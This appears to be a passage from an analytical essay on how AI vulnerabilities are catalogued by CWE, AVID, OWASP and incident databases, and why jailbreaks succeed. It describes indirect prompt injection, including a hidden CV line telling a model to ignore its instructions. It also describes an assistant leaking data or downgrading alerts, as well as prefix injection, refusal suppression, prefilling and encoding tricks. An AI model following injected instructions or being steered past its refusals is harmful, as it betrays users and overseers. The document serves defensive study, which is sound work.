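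The second category, MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, covers faults that also appear in many products without AI. MITRE repeats three of the four AI-specific weaknesses there, all except CWE-1039, perhaps so that people browsing the general list will see them. The two categories therefore have 20 entries in total but only 17 distinct weaknesses.

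### The prompt injection entry, field by field

Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024. MITRE published it that November, after CWE's AI Working Group commented on it. In the previous release, MITRE had only added a prompt injection example to CWE-77, the general entry for command injection.

MITRE's *CWE-1427* attributes the fault to how the product builds its prompts. The product inserts outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions. The entry's parent is now CWE-77, which groups prompt injection with attacks in which a program passes a visitor's text to the operating system. The comparison is limited. Parameterized queries solve the injection problem for databases, but MITRE explains that language models treat all instructions as legitimate, so a model often cannot recognize the malicious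 ones.

"Prompt injection" appears only as an alternate term. MITRE calls it an "attack-oriented term" for modifying prompts, "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". One technique can therefore exploit several weaknesses, and an analyst shouldn't give every prompt injection this label. In the mapping notes, MITRE asks analysts to confirm that the problem is improper neutralization while the product generates the prompt. Another entry may fit better, though MITRE doesn't say which, if the product put sensitive information in the prompt, if it took text from a third party it should not have trusted, or if the case is a jailbreak.

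That makes the purchasing assistant's case hard to classify, because its instruction came from a third party's web page. MITRE calls this indirect prompt injection, and the mapping notes suggest that it might need a different label. But in the longer description on the same page, MITRE advises developers to treat content from sources such as Wikipedia as potentially malicious, which suggests that CWE-1427 does apply, so two careful analysts could disagree.

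The field for consequences gives little indication of severity, which depends largely on what the model can reach. The same fault in prompt construction can have effects ranging from a racial slur in the model's output to an attacker running programs on the company's machine. The latter can happen when the product passes the model's output to a code interpreter.

Of the entry's fields, the detection field depends most on knowledge of attacks. MITRE recommends trying known prompt injection techniques and adapting them to the particular model or system. Reviewing the design can help too, but works best alongside such tests. For SQL injection, by contrast, a scanning tool can often find the fault in the code without attacking anything. Testers who start from CWE-1427 still need a good list of techniques, which CWE doesn't provide.

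MITRE illustrates the weakness with two small programs. The first prompts a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, whose numbers the user types in. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem about parrots after the second number, and the chatbot writes one. The fix is to reject any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because legitimate input has a rigid format, unlike an e-mail or a web page.

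The second program tells jokes and has a secret token in its instructions. When a user asks about the secret, the model may reveal it. MITRE first adds an instruction to refuse such requests, and says this significantly reduces the risk. But the instruction resembles PHP-Nuke's denylist, since it depends on the model recognizing every way of asking. MITRE then suggests a better fix, keeping the secret out of the prompt.

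MITRE's ratings of the mitigations are also questionable. It gives a high effectiveness rating to cleaning the input of misleading or dangerous characters and marking it as untrusted, but only a moderate one to building prompts that separate the user's text from the developer's. Yet by MITRE's description, attackers can write malicious instructions in plain language, which may contain no suspicious characters to remove. The entry includes no test results to support either rating.

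The real cases in the entry are a stronger argument for filing by weakness. In two of the four, prompt injection let an attacker exploit a second, ordinary weakness. One involved a library that turns questions into database queries and displays the results as charts. An attacker could use prompt injection to make it run arbitrary Python code instead of the chart code. This second weakness has its own label, CWE-94 (code injection), and its own fixes. If the library ran model-written code in a sandbox, the attacker could do far less damage, even though the model would still follow the malicious instruction.

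### What CWE 5.0 changes

In October 2026 MITRE changed the format of its entries in ways that could help with some of these problems. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* still has only one AI view. Its three new views appear to cover secure coding guides for Python, Go and programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. The AI view's totals of 17 and four date from April. The whole list has since grown by a net 12 weaknesses, to 956, and some of the additions may belong in the AI view.

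The new format has a field for dimensions, the aspects of a weakness that an entry is about. MITRE gives behavior, resource and technology as examples. In draft sample data, MITRE (2026) breaks "Improper Access Control" into a type of behavior (access control) and a property of that behavior (improper). The format also lets MITRE record the dimensions on which two related entries differ. For example, CWE-1427 and its parent involve much the same behavior, a failure to neutralize outside text, but in CWE-1427 the text goes into a prompt. An analyst who is unsure which label to choose could compare the dimensions instead of the titles.

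"Overlaps" is a new relation for the uncommon case where two entries describe some of the same flaws and neither is the parent of the other. It works in both directions. CWE-1426 and CWE-116 are a natural candidate, because a product that displays a model's answer without escaping it has failed both to validate AI output and to encode output properly. Marking the overlap would show people who count records that they need to look under both entries, though it wouldn't tell an analyst which label to use.

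MITRE has also added phases for the AI product life cycle, which it can use to show when a weakness arises, how to detect it and when to prevent it. The older phases fit AI badly. For example, MITRE puts advice about training the model under "Implementation" in CWE-1427 but puts similar advice under "Build and Compilation" in CWE-1426. The draft sample data includes an AI phase named "Prompting", though MITRE warns that the phases might change before release. The draft also has an "Attack-Focused" tag for alternate terms, which could let software that reads CWE recognize "prompt injection" as the name of an attack without interpreting MITRE's explanation.

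Older tools won't have to change immediately, because MITRE planned a parallel version, CWE 4.21, in the previous format, with most of the additional information in notes. MITRE is also starting a group to bring together its work on software, hardware and AI weaknesses, which fits Spring's view that AI belongs with the rest.

### Are four entries enough?

CWE has only four AI-specific weaknesses, compared with about 170 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS. Part of the difference is that many techniques can exploit one weakness. The existing CWE entries also contain few vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists 19 vulnerabilities labeled as prompt injection, the latest from October 2026 in the software development platform GitLab. A low count could also mean that analysts are choosing other labels, so it doesn't prove that CWE's list of AI weaknesses is complete.

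The main argument for filing by weakness is that most reported AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software faults. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. AI agents classified the records, and one agent critiqued another's classifications. About 2,000 records, or 1.57 percent, concerned AI. Roughly two-thirds of those were traditional faults in the AI supply chain, the software used to build and run AI systems. The rest involved adversarial attacks on AI.

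The reply is convincing for the two-thirds. Developers already know how to repair a path traversal or a missing permission check, and an AI-specific label would add little. The remaining third is still a large share for so few entries to cover, and it may have grown since 2025 as companies gave agents more tools and permissions. MITRE evidently sees room for more, since it has given the AI Working Group the task of finding and filling gaps in CWE's coverage of AI (*CWE Community WGs & SIGs*).

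The sample also overrepresents ordinary software faults. CVE developed around vulnerabilities in particular software products, and people who find a fault in a product's code know they can request a CVE number. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon may instead report it privately to the developer or post it online. Maugeri's data excludes any case without a CVE number, however serious it is.

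## The case for filing by effect and using several labels

Some flaws outside the CVE list have neither an attacker nor a known defect. For example, a hiring tool may rank women below equally qualified men, or a chatbot may recite a private phone number from its training data or recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. An analyst can't name a technique or a weakness behind such a flaw, but whoever reports it knows its effect.

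The third way of filing therefore starts with the effect. Technique, cause and life-cycle stage each get a separate field, which analysts leave empty until they know what to enter. Suppose a patient reports the dangerous dose today, and a month later an investigator finds that someone had planted the figure on a web page the chatbot read. The investigator can then fill in the technique without refiling the record. ATLAS would have had no place for the case until someone discovered the attack.

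One drawback is that effects depend on how people use a system. A model that confuses two street names does little harm in a novelist's software but could lead to a death in an ambulance dispatch system. A record filed by effect therefore has to name the product as well as the model.

### AVID's vulnerabilities and reports

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the US nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, comes close to this approach. It collects both deliberate and unintentional failures of AI models, datasets and systems. Its founders wanted it to connect the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which is built on CVE records, with the ATLAS case studies and the AI Incident Database, and to add unintentional failures.

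In AVID's *Database*, a report documents one occurrence of a failure, with evidence, and a vulnerability is a failure that recurs. An AVID vulnerability is therefore closer to a CWE weakness than to a CVE record, although OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* likens it to a CVE record. Many of the older entries fit neither meaning, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, a security robot that fell into a fountain, and a deepfake video of Ukraine's president. The first two are single events, and in the third the software presumably did what its makers intended.

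In their March survey, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities in AVID, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and only 10 reports. By mid-March AVID still listed 40 vulnerabilities, but its 2026 reports were numbered up to 709, and it had 33 older ones. A report published by May is numbered 1600 (AVID, 2026).

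AVID has deliberately kept its number of vulnerabilities unchanged. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the project is accepting new submissions only as reports for now, because people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Part of the difficulty is deciding where security ends and ethics begins. Tuovinen and Halunen note in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* that AI ethics treats security as one means of protecting values such as safety and privacy, so a leak of personal data can concern both fields.

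The number of reports has grown quickly because software produces many of them. AVID's tools import CVE records and the results of automated scanners such as garak, which sends a model batches of test prompts called probes. On March 17, AVID added 75 garak reports on one model, Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct, with one report for each probe. Fifteen of the probes hide text in different encodings, including Morse code and Braille, and a developer might well see those fifteen as one problem.

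Nor does every report describe a failure. AVID sorts reports into four types by strength of evidence:

- Issue: someone judged one example or a handful.
- Advisory: someone judged several incidents.
- Measurement: a test produced data and a score.
- Detection: the score was bad enough to cross a threshold or fail a statistical test.

The garak reports are measurements, so some may concern tests that the model mostly passed. The total reflects how much testing people have done more than how many flaws AI systems have.

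### Two views and one entry in full

AVID's own classification has two views. According to AVID's *Taxonomy Library*, the effect view is for auditors assessing a system's risks, and its three domains are security, ethics and performance. The lifecycle view is for developers. Its six stages, taken from a standard procedure for data-mining projects, are business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment. A record can have labels from both views.

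The first vulnerability in the database, AVID-2022-V001, shows how this works when there is no attacker. AVID (2022) published the entry that December. When bert-base-uncased, an early language model from Google, completes sentences, it shows significant gender bias and repeats negative social and professional stereotypes of women. Two detection reports support the entry. One used HONEST, which measures how often a model completes sentences with hurtful words, and the other used WinoBias, a set of sentences that tests whether a model ties occupations to one gender.

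The labels are Ethics for the domain, Group Fairness for the subcategory and Evaluation for the stage. The entry lists Hugging Face, which hosts the model for download, as the deployer and leaves the developer field blank. It credits Harry Saini of AVID and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face. It doesn't describe a technique, cause or fix, but a company thinking of using the model to sort job applications would still learn something important from it.

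The stage label is less useful. It is probably "Evaluation" because testers found the bias at that stage, but the bias almost certainly came from the text Google trained the model on. A developer who used the label to decide where to intervene would look at the wrong stage. CWE avoids this problem by recording when a mistake arises separately from how people can detect it, and a lifecycle field for AI flaws would need the same separation.

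A second entry shows how using several labels can go wrong. AVID (2023) describes software toolkits that run database queries or program code written by a language model. Users of one toolkit, boxcars.ai, could make it run code of their choice just by asking. The entry has three lifecycle stages and five subcategories: Software Vulnerability, Model Compromise, Software Compromise, Information Leak and Ingest Poisoning. All five subcategories belong to the security domain, but the entry's domain is Ethics. Ingest Poisoning refers to corrupted data, which the description never mentions.

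Searching the database for security problems by domain would miss this entry, while counting them by subcategory would include it five times. Every subcategory code starts with the initial of its domain, so AVID's software could prevent such contradictions by deriving the domain from the code.

The effect view also mixes different kinds of labels. The matrix that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce includes effects such as toxicity and information leaks, techniques (data poisoning, adversarial examples), and weaknesses (an over-permissive API, insufficient training data). In Report 1600, a WordPress plugin gave its owner's OpenAI access key to anyone who asked for it. The report is labeled Software Vulnerability, although the effect was a leak.

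The general argument for several labels still holds. Majumdar bases it on readers' different needs. Security staff want a severity score, policy staff want regulatory categories, and engineers want the stage of development. AVID has therefore made its own classification one of several in a shared library. Users can label the same records with ATLAS techniques or a company's private scheme, so no group has to wait for the others to agree on a single list. Because the records hold the evidence, nobody has to collect it again to apply a new classification.

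### Incidents are not vulnerabilities

The AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, takes filing by effect further. Krawczyk and colleagues describe its incidents as alleged harms or near-harms involving AI systems. Its cases include a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match and a stock market "flash crash" in which a trading algorithm played a part. Each record gives a date, the organization alleged to have deployed the system, and the people harmed or nearly harmed. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 separate incidents.

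An incident is an event, while a vulnerability is a condition that may exist for years before anyone exploits it. The WordPress plugin was vulnerable even if no stranger ever took a key from it. One vulnerability can lead to hundreds of incidents, and some incidents, such as the deepfake, involve no vulnerability. Counting incidents therefore shows where people are harmed, but not how many vulnerabilities need fixing.

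Editors can add further classifications to an incident. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the harm. It requires four elements: someone who was harmed, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behavior and the harm. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records the system's purpose, the technology it used, and the probable cause of its failure. Because the cause is rarely clear from news stories, annotators can state how confident they are and attach the supporting passage. This is sensible because it lets them record a likely cause without presenting it as established.

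### Judging an attack by the behavior it produces

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) applies the same idea to penetration testing. It proposes counting a test as successful if an attacker with realistic access can make the system behave in a way that violates one of its operational objectives, meaning the outcomes it is supposed to protect. Testers normally count an attack as successful when they get into something they shouldn't, such as a server or an account, and the paper argues that this misses attacks in which nobody breaks in.

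The main example is an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. The company might set the objective that the assistant never downgrades a serious alert without a human analyst's confirmation. A tester plants an instruction in a document that the assistant will retrieve. If the assistant obeys it and downgrades a serious alert without confirmation, the test has succeeded, even though no password or server was compromised.

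The company has to set its objectives before the test. An objective like "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague, because testers could argue afterwards about whether an answer violated it. Testers then work out which behavior affects each objective, how an attacker could influence that behavior, and what would count as failure. Since a model may respond differently to the same input, they repeat each scenario and report how often the attack succeeds. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also define weaker results. Testers record a conditional penetration if the attack works only with certain permissions or settings, and a "behavioral susceptibility" if it changes the assistant's behavior without violating an objective.

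The proposed record keeps the attacker's access, the route of influence, the resulting behavior, the violated objective and the success rate as separate items, which suits the third position well. But it has no item for the cause, so a tester could complete it without deciding where the weakness lies. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say the weakness may be in the model, the prompt, the retrieval system, the tool permissions or elsewhere.

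The proposal also still requires an attacker. If the assistant downgrades an alert by itself, it treats this as a quality control issue. The gender bias entry would not qualify either, so the proposal covers only part of what AVID collects. It includes a worked example but no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether two teams testing the same system would reach the same verdict.

### Sorting the OWASP lists

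The best-known lists of AI security problems mix techniques, weaknesses and effects. They come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit whose Top 10 for ordinary web applications many developers know. OWASP (2023) presented its first draft for language model applications as a list of "vulnerability types". In the 2025 edition, five of the ten items are fairly clearly a technique, a weakness or an effect, and the other five are ambiguous (OWASP, 2025).

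| Item | Closest type | Why it is clear or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | Technique | Ambiguous: the definition turns on how the model's behavior changes |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Effect | Clear: attacks, bugs and memorized training data can all cause it |
| 3. Supply Chain | Weakness | Ambiguous: it covers outdated components and deliberate tampering |
| 4. Data and Model Poisoning | Technique | Clear: someone manipulates what the model learns |
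| 5. Improper Output Handling | Weakness | Clear: much the same as CWE-1426, on unchecked model output |
| 6. Excessive Agency | Weakness | Clear: an alternate term for CWE-250, on unnecessary privileges |
| 7. System Prompt Leakage | Effect | Ambiguous: the underlying fault is putting secrets in the prompt or relying on it for access control |
| 8. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Weakness | Ambiguous: it also covers attacks on the stored data that a model searches |
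| 9. Misinformation | Effect | Clear: the model states falsehoods, usually without an attacker |
| 10. Unbounded Consumption | Weakness | Ambiguous: the fault is a missing limit on use, but the name describes the result |

The name "prompt injection" still describes an attack, but OWASP's definition has changed over time and is now close to describing an effect. In a later 2023 draft, OWASP (2023) defined it as an attacker manipulating a model through crafted inputs. The 2025 definition refers instead to prompts that change the model's behavior in unintended ways, and one of its examples has no attacker. A company hides an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant who uses a chatbot to polish a résumé triggers it by accident.

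OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, is just as mixed. Memory and Context Poisoning is a technique and closely matches the ATLAS entry on context poisoning. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication is a weakness. Cascading Failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, is an effect, and so is Rogue Agents, which covers agents that depart from their intended purpose. The purchasing assistant's case would fit at least three of the ten items: Agent Goal Hijack, Memory and Context Poisoning, and Tool Misuse and Exploitation.

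None of this matters much for the lists' main purpose of telling busy developers what to worry about. A developer who reads about both prompt injection and excessive agency learns about an attack and a fault that makes the attack worse. It becomes a problem when someone labels records with the items and then counts them.

### Counting one fault several times

The main objection to using several labels is that one fault can appear in the totals more than once. This could happen with the WordPress plugin, the biased language model and the purchasing assistant that e-mailed a price list to an attacker.

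| Record | Effect | Technique | Weakness | OWASP 2025 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing assistant | Data leak | Prompt injection | Outside text mixed with instructions; permission to e-mail outsiders | Prompt Injection; Sensitive Information Disclosure; Excessive Agency |
| WordPress plugin | Data leak | Direct request | No access check on the key | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| bert-base-uncased | Gender bias | None | Unknown | No clear match |

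Under the OWASP list, three records receive four labels in total, and one record has none. An analyst could report that half of the labels concern disclosure, or that two-thirds of the records do. Neither figure can be compared with the single case of prompt injection, since that case is also one of the disclosures. Requiring one label per record wouldn't help, because one analyst could file the purchasing assistant under Prompt Injection and another under Excessive Agency, and both would be right.

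Separate fields remove most of the problem. The effect column contains two leaks and one case of bias, for a total of three records. The technique column also totals three if "none" counts as an answer. An analyst can then combine columns, for example to count the leaks that involved prompt injection. Here, one of the two leaks did, and the two need different repairs, which an analyst could not have learned from the effect column alone.

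The reply works less well inside a single field. The purchasing assistant has two weaknesses, so the weakness column has more entries than there are records, just as the boxcars.ai entry has five subcategories. Analysts can mark one value as primary, or count each record once however many values it has, but they must agree on the rule before publishing totals. The values within a field must also be of one type. AVID's effect view is a separate field, but an analyst who adds up its security subcategories would still be mixing techniques, weaknesses and effects.

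Each additional field also makes the form more work to fill in. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records in the AI Incident Database contain only the basic facts, and that editors apply the optional classifications inconsistently. Majumdar says that long forms discouraged nearly all of AVID's early contributors, and AVID now has an AI tool that drafts a complete report from a single web address. The tool may fill in more fields, but someone still has to check them. Report 1600 lists OpenAI as the plugin's developer, although OpenAI only issued the key that the plugin leaked.

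## Can an attack on a language model be separated from its cause?

Separate fields let an analyst leave the cause of a flaw blank until someone finds it, which could take a long time for attacks on language models. In April 2026, MITRE attached a research note to its AI view and to both categories inside it. MITRE writes there that AI attacks are "still difficult to distinguish" from weaknesses, and that the AI Working Group has discussed the subject many times. Most recent research is about either the attacks or the design of AI systems, and the projects that look for weaknesses are at an early stage.

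The note is about CWE 4.20, but the problem remains in CWE 5.0. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of the CWE 5.0 entry for CWE-1427, still includes the advice that a jailbreak or an indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause, and it still doesn't name one. The only change MITRE logged for October was to the examples. The new format lets MITRE put a version and date on each research note, so readers will at least be able to see how old each one is.

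MITRE avoids the problem by describing insecure behavior, whatever its source. It doubts that the boundary between control (the instructions that decide what a program does) and data (the material it works on) matters as much for a weakness catalog as it does to many AI researchers. A catalog that describes behavior can therefore list "the assistant carries out instructions it finds on web pages" as a weakness.

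But those words also describe a successful attack. In the SQL example, an analyst can report three separate things: wiley typed a quotation mark and a condition, the program pasted the text into a command, and the database returned everyone's items. For the purchasing assistant, there is almost no separate middle step to report, because the attacker wrote an instruction and the assistant followed it. An analyst could enter "followed an instruction from a web page" as the attack or as its cause, and a weakness entry is only useful if it adds something to that description.

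### Commands and data in one stream

With SQL, the middle statement is easy to write because a program can send the command and the visitor's text separately. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. Products put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and only training makes the model treat the text after them differently.

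In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a similar fix. The post gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A developer can prevent text in a CV from running as a database command by sending the CV as a parameter, but can only reduce the chance that a model will follow instructions in it.

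Researchers are developing detectors for malicious instructions, training that gives the developer's instructions priority, and ways to mark outside text as data. David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking the data makes injection harder, but regards all three as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. David C concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

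David C's point about repair doesn't quite contradict MITRE's point about description, because one can describe a condition that nobody knows how to remove. But a developer who finds a weakness label on a record will usually look for a fix, and here the comparison with SQL suggests one that doesn't exist.

The comparison holds well at the point where a product uses the model's output. CVE Find reproduces a 2024 note to CWE-1426, the entry on unchecked model output. According to the note, many vulnerabilities reported as prompt injection seem to be typical injection attacks in which the malicious input comes from the model instead of directly from the attacker. The note compares them to second-order SQL injection, where an attacker stores text that does no harm until another part of the program later inserts it into a command. If a product puts a model's answer into a database query, its developer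 can use a parameterized query, which works as well here as it does against ordinary SQL injection.

"Prompt injection" therefore covers two places where a product may mix commands with data. The first is the prompt, which has no equivalent of a parameterized query. The second is any point where the product passes the model's answer to a database, browser or operating system, and developers have known for decades how to protect those points.

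### Does "improper neutralization" name a cause?

The word "improper" in the title of CWE-1427 implies that there is a proper way to neutralize input. SQL has one, so the label CWE-89 separates products that paste text into commands from products that don't. Prompts have one only when the input has a rigid format, as in MITRE's example of a chatbot that accepts only CWE numbers. Any product that passes e-mails or web pages to a language model has the weakness to some degree, so labeling it CWE-1427 adds little more than the fact that it uses a language model to read other people's text.

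The entry also covers mistakes by different companies. MITRE says the fault can arise when a developer designs the product or when training doesn't account for malicious inputs, and often one company trains the model and another builds the product. MITRE also marks the weakness as both "primary" and "resultant", meaning that it can exist independently or result from another weakness, so an analyst who has chosen CWE-1427 may still not have found the root cause.

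NVIDIA raises a related objection to CVE records for AI models. It argues that most AI attack techniques exploit properties of machine-learning systems in general, so a record for one model only repeats that such attacks exist. This argument works better against individual CVE records than against weakness entries, since a property that many products share naturally belongs in a catalog of types. But NVIDIA also describes most of these cases as normal model behavior that somebody exploits in an unsafe application, which would put the cause in the application.

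A more precise entry is possible, because testers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. For example, they can ask a model to summarize long documents that each have a harmless question in the middle, such as one about the capital of France, and count how often it answers the question instead of treating it as part of the text. Zverev and colleagues have proposed a formal measure of this kind of separation. The result would describe a condition of the model that can be found without an attacker, much as the surname O'Reilly can expose a badly built SQL command. Separation is a matter of degree, so a catalog would have to say how much is enough.

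### Limiting what outside text can trigger

David C suggests calling the problem a confused deputy instead, meaning a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority. The supplier who wrote the hidden line couldn't send e-mail from the buyer's account, but the assistant could. The post links confused deputies to an existing weakness, CWE-441. Developers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers should limit the damage with ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

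A discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X produced a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the purchasing assistant would lose its access to company e-mail when it opened the supplier's page, so any instruction there to send out a price list would fail. But an assistant that is supposed to read customers' messages and then change their orders could no longer do both without some further check.

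David C names a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection by design. Their system, CaMeL, plans the steps of a task from the user's request alone, so text that the agent reads along the way can't add a step. If an employee asks only for a supplier recommendation, a web page can't make the agent send an e-mail. The page could still supply false content for a planned step, so the agent might recommend the wrong supplier because of false claims on that supplier's page.

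These designs leave the model as easy to fool as before. The price list leak therefore has two root causes, and removing either would have prevented it. CWE calls this a chain, which MITRE defines as a set of weaknesses that an attacker must be able to reach one after another. Taking away the assistant's permissions wouldn't prevent the false recommendation, though, because recommending suppliers is the assistant's job. The same hidden line on the same page can thus exploit different weaknesses depending on the attacker's goal, so analysts can't identify the weakness from the technique alone.

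### Why jailbreaks work

A jailbreak usually involves no third party and no borrowed authority. Any weakness in the model lies in how it learned to refuse.

*Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei and colleagues, proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and later work still starts from them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. In prefix injection, the user asks the model to begin its answer with a word such as "Absolutely!" Training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions like this one, and once the answer has begun that way, a refusal would be an odd continuation. In refusal suppression, the user forbids the phrases that refusals normally contain.

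The other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns to read from a large amount of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a harmful request in a form that its safety training never covered, such as an unusual encoding. If so, garak's fifteen encoding probes all test for the same weakness.

If these explanations are right, people could classify jailbreaks by cause. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to do this, basing its classification on the domains of language that a model's training covered. But it calls the two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood, so people would have to revise a catalog organized by cause whenever the explanations changed.

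Later experiments give some support to mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that its safety training didn't cover anything like the combination. A team could therefore mark every technique in a catalog as defended while its model still has the weakness.

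*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that break off partway and may lead a model to complete them with harmful text. Safety training on some types of incomplete prompt didn't carry over to most of the others, as mismatched generalization predicts, and the paper concludes that the model had learned surface patterns. It also finds signs of competing objectives, since stopping abruptly to refuse goes against the model's earlier training to keep a text coherent. Because one experiment fits both explanations, an analyst would have to guess to assign these jailbreaks a single cause.

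Broader training can do better. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models to treat a disguised request as they would treat the plain one. One version compares the models' answers and another their internal activity. Both made models of several sizes safer, but the first cut jailbreaks by much more. The approach also reduces sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Perhaps both problems come from models responding to features of a prompt that shouldn't matter.

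A comparison with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, weakens that inference. DPO doesn't specifically train for consistency, but it often reduced jailbreaks by as much or more, though it also reduced helpfulness more. If two different methods reduce the same problem, the success of one is not strong evidence about the cause.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

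A third explanation concerns where in an answer safety training has its effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, compared the Gemma and Llama-2 models before and after such training. At each position in an answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The difference between two models at position t can be measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

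D(t) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token x, q(x) is the probability from the original model, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the two models agree, D is zero. Qi and colleagues found that D was large for the first few tokens of a response and small afterwards, because safety training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal.

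This would explain several techniques. Prefix injection gets the model to open with agreement. In prefilling, which some developer interfaces allow, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. An attacker can also change the settings for how the model picks each token, making it less likely to start with a refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) examined prefilling with 100 harmful instructions, starting the answer with longer and longer stretches of harmful text. It concludes that protection at the beginning is far from adequate, and cites earlier work in which refusals typically began within the first 20 tokens.

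The explanation also suggests a repair, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) comes close to testing one. It introduces training in stages and compares it with standard DPO by measuring how strongly the two methods suppress each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, where standard training has usually lost most of its effect, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also resisted prefilling better, as the explanation predicts. The result doesn't prove that depth made the difference, because the new training may have changed other things as well, but few proposed causes of jailbreaks have been tested even this much.

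*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model write an assessment before deciding how to respond. The effect of safety training then extends over the assessment and peaks around the decision, after which the versions with and without safety training converge again. The protection is better placed, but the text after the decision seems to have little protection of its own.

Other research suggests that models can detect that an answer they are writing is harmful but do not normally use that information to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens a model's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal state there. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly that state differed from the state during a harmless one. Inserting the marker could also make the model stop partway through a harmful answer.

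*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes similar results from Zhao and colleagues, who found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal. The paper also cites studies that found several independent signals that affect refusal, so there may be no single part of a model to repair.

When a model writes out its reasoning, people can sometimes see the failure in that reasoning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) examined cases in which a model identified a risk but then reasoned its way to answering. Some models added a warning and gave the harmful answer anyway. Others concluded that the request was probably innocent, or failed to follow the prompt's contradictory logic. The paper attributes the failures mainly to poor analysis of the risk rather than failure to notice it,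 and recommends different fixes for different patterns.

These accounts may be compatible. Narrow safety training could produce a model that detects harm throughout an answer but acts on it only in the first few words. The accounts would then describe the same failure at different levels, and a catalog needs to describe it at the level where someone can look for the fault and repair it.

### A test for a weakness entry

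Two tests would help distinguish a real weakness entry from a renamed attack. Someone should be able to check for the weakness without naming an attack, and fixing it should stop several techniques. CWE-89 passes both tests. A reviewer can see in the code whether it pastes text into a command, and a parameterized query stops many forms of SQL injection, including ones nobody has invented yet. "Fails to block an empty comment next to UNION" is true of PHP-Nuke but passes neither test.

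| Candidate | Where the fault is | Can someone check it without naming an attack? | Does repair stop several techniques? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Model | Not yet; there is no agreed measurement | Unknown |
| Refusals that fail when the same request takes another form | Model | Yes, by comparing refusals across languages and formats | Partly; broad training helps, but narrow training may not carry over |
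| Safety training that affects only the first tokens | Model | Yes, with access to the model before and after training | Probably; the best evidence is for prefilling |
| Detected harm that doesn't lead to refusal | Model | Yes, with access to the model's internal state or reasoning | Possibly; early results are promising |
| Poor separation of instructions from data | Model | Yes, with a harmless instruction in a document | It should, but no complete repair exists |
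| Improper neutralization in prompts (CWE-1427) | Mainly the surrounding system | Yes for rigid input formats; hard for free text | Only for rigid formats |
| Unchecked model output (CWE-1426) | Surrounding system | Yes, by reading the code that uses the output | Yes for commands and scripts; less so for ordinary prose |
| Unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) | Surrounding system | Yes, by comparing permissions with the job | Yes, though it limits the harm without stopping the model from obeying |
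| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | Surrounding system | Yes, by requesting the action without permission | Yes |

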